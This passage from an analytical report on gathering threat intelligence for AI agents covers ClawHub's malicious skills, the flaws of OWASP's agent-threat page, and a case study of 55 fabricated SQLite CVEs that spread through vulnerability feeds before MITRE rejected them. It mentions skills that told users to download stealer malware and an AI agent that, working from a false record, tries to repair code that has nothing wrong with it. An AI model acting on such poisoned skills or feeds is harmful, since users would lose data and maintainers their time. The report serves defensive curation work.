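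Hashes avoid both problems, but Antiy published only 15 for its 1,184 packages, and at least one of those is for malware that a skill told users to download. They are also MD5 hashes, an old type for which people can deliberately create two different files with the same hash. *OpenClaw Turns to VirusTotal After Malicious Skills Expose Agent Security Gaps* (Verma, 2026) reports that ClawHub now calculates a SHA-256 hash, a much safer type, for every skill. A collector should save the SHA-256 hash of the package and of each file inside it.

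The evidence matters because verdicts change. Koi and Antiy identified the Mac malware as Atomic Stealer, while OpenSourceMalware thought its sample was probably a new form of NovaStealer. VirusTotal flagged 36.2% of the ClawHub skills in Holzbauer and colleagues' collection, but only 7.75% in Koc and colleagues' larger collection from the end of May. The skills had changed, and the scanner may have changed too. Koc and colleagues therefore recommend saving the scanner's version, the time of each scan, and earlier revisions of the skill.

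### OWASP's threat-intelligence page

OWASP's *AI Agent Skill Threat Intelligence* lists campaigns, statistics and groups of attackers, and is presented as real-time, but it has problems as a source for a collector. A program that doesn't run the page's scripts gets only "Loading real campaign data..." in place of some of the live data. The page also contains leftover instructions from a website template. It is labelled as updated daily, with a last update of 22 March 2026, yet it describes a dataset from April.

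OWASP's page names three groups: DarkClaw from Eastern Europe, SkillForge from the Asia-Pacific region and AgentChaos from North America. It gives a motive, methods and a starting date for each, but no source, account name or example of a malicious skill. Koi, OpenSourceMalware and Antiy don't mention any of these groups in their reports on ClawHavoc, and the OWASP page doesn't mention ClawHavoc or hightower6eu. The groups may exist, but a collector has no way to connect them to any known attack and shouldn't store them as established facts.

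The statistics on OWASP's page probably count merely flawed skills as malicious. The page lists 1,567 of 4,247 scanned skills, or 37%, as malicious, and reports that the number scanned had risen by 263 since February. February's number was therefore 3,984, the size of a Snyk study that Holzbauer and colleagues cite. Snyk found security flaws in 36.82% of those skills, including minor ones such as careless handling of passwords. The title of Snyk's own article may have encouraged the mistake, because it mentions 1,467 "malicious payloads", which is 36.82% of 3,984.

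The page's summary of a scan by a project called Agent Threat Rules is much better, because it links to the individual findings and the method. The scan covered 101,280 skills and MCP definitions and flagged 1,434 files, or 1.4%. The page reports separately that a manual analysis confirmed 751 skills as malicious. A collector could import the findings with their original source, store the flagged files as leads and check the evidence for the 751.

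## The invented SQLite vulnerabilities

In late July 2026, MITRE published a batch of CVEs for invented flaws in SQLite, a database library that phones, browsers and many other programs use to store data. SQLite has no particular connection with AI agents, but MCPThreatHive and other tools that collect data on agent threats use the same feeds, and an invented flaw in an MCP server could enter those feeds in the same way.

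### From a new GitHub account to the NVD

The reports came from a new GitHub repository under the account programmervuln, which published 55 security advisories. Many were about SQLite, and others were about libraw, an image library, and ESP32-audioI2S, an audio library. Anyone can request a CVE through MITRE's public form. *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (Coopersmith, 2026) explains that MITRE and most other CNAs work on "the honor system" when they assign CVEs for other people's software. They trust the requester to have checked the facts, because they often lack the money or access to do it themselves.

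Time stamps from three sources show how quickly the records spread: CIRCL's *CVE-2026-51304 (GCVE-0-2026-51304)* (2026); the revision log in *CVE-2026-51302* (2026), from the Dutch national cybersecurity centre (NCSC-NL); and *CVE-2026-51298 sqlite* (Nair, 2026), a report in Red Hat's bug tracker.

| Date (2026, times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 June | MITRE reserves the CVE numbers |
| 27 July, 15:41 to 16:17 | NCSC-NL, Red Hat and the NVD copy the first published records |
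| 28 July, 13:13 | a Fedora maintainer calls two of the records bogus |
| 28 July, 14:29 | the first severity score for CVE-2026-51302 reaches NCSC-NL |
| 29 July, 00:27 | Red Hat's assessment of CVE-2026-51302 reaches NCSC-NL |
| 29 July, 08:59 | NCSC-NL issues a public advisory |
| 29 July, 14:24 | SQLite's creator objects |
| 30 July | JFrog publishes its tests, and MITRE publishes more of the CVEs |
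| 31 July, 14:34 | MITRE rejects the CVEs |

Petr Khartskhaev, who maintains SQLite for the Linux distribution Fedora, called two of the reports "completely bogus" in Red Hat's tracker an hour before the first score appeared. Red Hat later gave another record from the same repository the highest possible score anyway.

Richard Hipp, who created SQLite, learned of the reports when security analysts emailed him. Hipp (2026), in *Fake CVEs against SQLite*, complained that MITRE accepts CVEs from anybody without validation but requires a lot of validation before removing one. He later wrote that MITRE never contacted the SQLite developers. MITRE published at least six more of the CVEs the day after his complaint, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-51290* (2026) shows that one of these still received a score of 9.1. A forum user suggested that SQLite become a CNA, which would let it control its own CVEs,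 but Hipp thought this involved too much process.

### Who gave which score

Accounts disagree about who rated the flaws. Afek Berger of JFrog writes in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slops* (Berger, 2026) that the NVD quickly flagged them as critical and that CISA agreed. The Next Web's *Someone posted 55 vulnerabilities in days. 54 were AI-invented* also attributes the rating to the NVD. But on 29 July, the NVD's *CVE-2026-51302 Detail* (2026) had no score from NIST, only the note "NVD assessment not yet provided". The NVD also displays other organisations' scores, which can easily be mistaken for its own.

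MITRE's original record had no score either. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026) reproduces it, with "n/a" for the vendor, the product and the version.

The first score, 9.8, almost certainly came from CISA. The change history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026) shows that the score was added along with the kind of short assessment CISA adds to new CVEs and a weakness type that the NVD credits to CISA. SC Media's *Bogus SQLite vulnerabilities highlight flaws in CVE pipeline* is therefore right to attribute the enrichment to CISA.

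Red Hat, whose Linux products include SQLite, scored the flaw 10.0 and soon lowered the score to 7.6. Its first scoring code differed from CISA's only in the item indicating that an attack could affect more than SQLite itself. Truesec's *False CVE in Overwhelmed Verification System* gives the CVE's severity as 10.0 without mentioning Red Hat. Baba Aissa (2026), in *Aucun risque pour la sécurité*, describes a notice rated 10 out of 10 that NIST, CISA and the Dutch centre all repeated. A collector that stored only the number would also omit who assigned it.

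### What JFrog found in the code

CVE-2026-51302 supposedly described a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory after freeing it. By then the memory may contain data an attacker put there. According to the advisory, when SQLite 3.41 evaluated an expression in a query, the function `exprComputeOperands` kept reading a temporary register after `sqlite3ReleaseTempReg` had released it.

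Berger found that the second function wasn't in SQLite 3.41. The developers added it in mid-2025, more than two years after that version. The first function does exist, but it doesn't free any memory. It adds a temporary register's number to a list so that SQLite can reuse the register. The claimed error therefore can't happen there.

JFrog also built the official release in an isolated container with AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors. It then ran the advisory's sample query, which was supposed to trigger the flaw, but the query finished normally.

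JFrog checked five more SQLite records in the same way:

| CVE | Claim in the advisory | SQLite's code | Result of the sample input |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-51297 | `jsonBlobEdit` uses freed memory in 3.41 | 3.41 has no such function | SQLite rejects it as malformed JSON |
| CVE-2026-51296 | the error is at lines 3555 and 3575 | the file has 2,706 lines | it fails while SQLite reads the JSON |
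| CVE-2026-51300 | the error is at lines 1012 and 1026 | a comment and an unrelated request for memory | runs normally |
| CVE-2026-51303 | version 3.51.3 fixed the flaw | 3.51.3 didn't change that file | SQLite rejects it as invalid SQL |
| CVE-2026-51304 | SQLite reads a list after deleting it | SQLite clears the pointer to the list immediately | runs normally |

The failed inputs alone are weak evidence. Three of them never reached the code in question, and a demonstration can fail even when the flaw is real. Reading the code provides much stronger evidence, especially for CVE-2026-51302, where the advisory is wrong about what the function does.

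Even a missing function or line may only mean that the report names the wrong version. The advisory was about SQLite 3.41, but Khartskhaev noticed that lines 3555 to 3575 fit the newest version, 3.53.4, so the advisory was probably based on recent code. Khartskhaev also read the newer code and found that the function returns immediately whenever it frees memory, so it can't use that memory afterwards.

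JFrog concluded that 54 of the 55 advisories were complete fabrications. The other described a real bug, but nobody had verified its CVE metadata. Berger doesn't identify that advisory, and he gives detailed evidence only for the six SQLite records. CVE-2026-51290 and CVE-2026-51298 are among the other 49 and also concern SQLite, so SC Media's summary is wrong that those 49 all concern libraw and ESP32-audioI2S.

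JFrog ran the advisories through GPTZero, which estimates whether a model wrote a text, and it flagged them. That helps explain where the advisories came from, but whether a model wrote a report would be a bad test of whether the flaw is real. Voss reports in *Six Bugs That Never Existed* that SQLite 3.53.4 consisted mostly of fixes for bugs that AI had discovered. A collector that discarded everything written by a model could lose reports of such bugs.

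### Checks before a record enters the database

Berger's warning signs include references to code that doesn't exist, no link to a fix, and no confirmation from the maintainer. A collector can check for each of these automatically, but every check would also hold back some reports of real flaws.

The program can check a function by downloading the source code of the cited version and searching for the function's name. This would have caught CVE-2026-51302 and CVE-2026-51297, but not CVE-2026-51304, whose function exists but takes two arguments instead of the one the advisory gives. Some genuine records don't name a function. *CVE-2026-7064*, a cveNotify repost about a flaw in the MCP server browser-tools-mcp, refers only to "some unknown processing" of one file. The collector would wrongly hold this record back if it treated the lack of a function name as a failed check.

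Line numbers are less useful because they change whenever somebody adds code above them. The check would have caught CVE-2026-51296 but passed CVE-2026-51300, whose lines exist but have nothing to do with the claim. It could also hold back a real flaw reported against the wrong version, or one in code that the developers haven't released yet. SQLite's list of CVEs includes CVE-2019-19317, a bug that existed only in a development version. The program should search other versions before it counts a missing function or line against a report.

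A fix commit is good evidence because it usually means that the developers accepted the report. SQLite had a real use-after-free in its JSON code, CVE-2024-0232, and fixed it in version 3.43.2. Comparing two versions of one file easily disproved the claimed fix for CVE-2026-51303. But a collector that required a fix would leave out flaws before they are fixed, when users most need a warning. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 flaws that Anthropic reported in a project to find vulnerabilities with its models. Of these, 7,349 were public by November and 217 were marked as fixed. Even if all 217 were among the public ones, the requirement would hold back 97% of the public findings. Some of those should be held back, since the developers of curl, a tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did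 not describe vulnerabilities, but most of the others are probably real.

Asking the maintainer worked well for SQLite because Hipp answered, but many maintainers of small agent projects don't. The browser-tools-mcp project hadn't responded when its CVE appeared, and neither had the maintainer of the MCP database server whose read-only check getcommit.dev bypassed. GCVE has a record of a flaw in localGPT, a language-model tool whose vendor "did not respond in any way". If the collector required maintainers to confirm each flaw, neglected projects would seem to have none.

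Berger also treats a CVE's absence from SQLite's list as evidence against the CVE and calls the list a gold standard. That overrates the list, because SQLite's developers don't write or track CVEs and often hear of one weeks after they have fixed the bug. The list's page asks readers to report any that are missing.

Berger also lists empty product fields as a warning sign. But a user on the SQLite forum writes that MITRE often puts "n/a" there, so the check would flag many honest reports. It would also have stopped catching CVE-2026-51302 within days, because by 30 July the NVD's data included a product name and version for it.

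A better rule would treat contradictions and gaps differently. If the cited function never existed in any version, the claimed fix changed nothing, or the maintainer has examined the report and denies it, the collector should hold the record until a person has read it. If the record only lacks a function name, a fix or a reply, the collector should add it as unconfirmed. This rule would admit the flaws in browser-tools-mcp and localGPT and hold CVE-2026-51303. CVE-2026-51302 might still pass, because both of its functions exist in newer versions. The collector would flag the version as doubtful, but someone would have to read the code to discover that the error is impossible.

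The source of the report can help with such cases. Once several advisories from programmervuln had failed, the collector could have held the rest for review, including CVE-2026-51302. That would also have delayed the one real bug, but the delay seems acceptable given that the other 54 were false.

A more careful forger could copy function names and line numbers from the right version and pass every text search. Somebody would then have to run the proof of concept in isolation, because its existence alone is little evidence that the flaw is real. CISA apparently noted that a proof of concept was available for CVE-2026-51302, but nobody seems to have run it before the score appeared. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, reports that fake AI-written proofs of concept are now common for prominent flaws. The most common reason his team rejects a GitHub repository is that it contains no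 exploit code.

A language model can do some of the reading. Hipp says that SUSE, another Linux company, gave many of the CVEs to Claude, which classified them as "fabricated". But models also flag harmless code as flawed, as happened in the scans of MCP servers, so their output is better used to decide what a person reads first.

### How long the false records lasted

MITRE rejected the CVEs on 31 July, just under four days after the first ones appeared. It replaced each description with a notice that begins "DO NOT USE THIS CVE RECORD". The NVD followed 43 minutes later and removed the scores. Some other databases also recorded the rejection. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026) shows only the rejection, and OffSeq's *CVE-2026-51303 has been rejected* (2026) remains available for reference with the rejection as its title.

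NCSC-NL withdrew its advisory on Monday, 3 August. It had originally written that SQLite's developers had released updates to fix the flaw, a detail that wasn't in MITRE's record. NCSC-NL crossed out this text and explained that a language model had very probably invented the vulnerability. But it didn't change the data fields, so a program that reads the file still gets a score of 10.0 and a list of affected versions.

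The Linux companies' files changed slowly too. SUSE first published a file on CVE-2026-51304 on 30 July, a day after Hipp reported its experiment with Claude, and still rated the flaw "important" on 1 August. Red Hat updated its own file on 4 August. The updated file listed 106 products as unaffected, one as affected and four as fixed, although the flaw never existed. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-51300* now includes a statement that the CVE is fictitious, below a description that begins "A flaw was found in SQLite". Red Hat's *CVE-2026-51302 sqlite* (2026), an entry that a program had created on the first day, still had the status "NEW" in late August.

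Other copies had no warning. OSV's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026) still gave the false description on 21 August, with a score of 7.5 from an unnamed source. On 25 August, Averlon's *CVE-2026-51303* still rated that flaw critical, at 9.8.

On 14 November, fifteen weeks after the rejection, OpenCVE displayed the rejection notice for CVE-2026-51302 next to "10.0 Critical". Its change history suggests that the rejection raised the score. CISA's 9.8 disappeared along with the original record, and Red Hat's old 10.0 replaced it. A collector that selected records by severity would still collect this one unless it checked the status.

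A collector that searches descriptions for a keyword such as "sqlite" will miss the rejection, because the notice doesn't mention SQLite, and will keep its old copy of the record. A relevance filter like MCPThreatHive's would probably discard the notice for the same reason. The collector therefore has to request each stored record again by its number and apply any rejection before it filters. It should then remove the score and otherwise treat the record like one of OpenClaw's withdrawn advisories.

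MITRE apparently rejected the whole batch, which may have included the one real bug. A collector that has separate evidence for a flaw should keep that flaw under its own identifier when the CVE disappears.

Anything written from the record also has to reflect the rejection. Halo Security's *SQLite Use-After-Free in Expression Evaluation Leads to Denial of Service* expanded the false description into a page with an attack path and instructions to find every application that contains the affected version. The page was still up on 3 August without a warning. Wiz's *CVE-2026-51294*, which is labelled as AI-generated, explains that the CVE was rejected and that nobody needs to do anything. A collector should save the version of the record that each summary was based on, so that it can delete or rewrite the summary when the record changes. Berger warns that an AI agent working from a false record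 may try to repair code that has nothing wrong with it.

### Why agreement between feeds proved little

NCSC-NL's record of CVE-2026-51302 lists descriptions from the CVE Program, the NVD and Red Hat, and each had the status "valid". The first two are identical, and Red Hat's is a longer version of the same claim. All three cite the same file in programmervuln's repository. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, repeated the text on the day it appeared. For a collector that required three sources before accepting a flaw, this one would have met that requirement in less than 33 hours.

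A calculation with invented numbers shows how much copying matters. Suppose that 5% of new records are false, and that a careful reviewer accepts every real record and one in five false ones. If three reviewers work separately, a false record gets past all of them with a probability of 0.2³, or 0.8%. The share of false records among those accepted by all three is then:

(0.05 × 0.008) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.008) ≈ 0.04%

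If the second and third reviewers copy the first, the 0.008 becomes 0.2 and the share rises to about 1%. If nobody checks, the share stays at 5%. The database contains the same three matching entries in all three cases, so a collector can't distinguish the cases from the agreement alone.

An automated collector can do better by tracing references back and counting original sources. Every early record of CVE-2026-51302 leads to one GitHub file, so they count as one source. A second source should count only if somebody there read the code or ran the test. Khartskhaev and JFrog did this independently for CVE-2026-51296 and found no flaw, which is much stronger evidence than four databases repeating a description.

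The same applies to reports about the fabrication. The Next Web and SC Media both repeat JFrog's result for the 55 advisories, so JFrog's audit is still the only source for the figure of 54.
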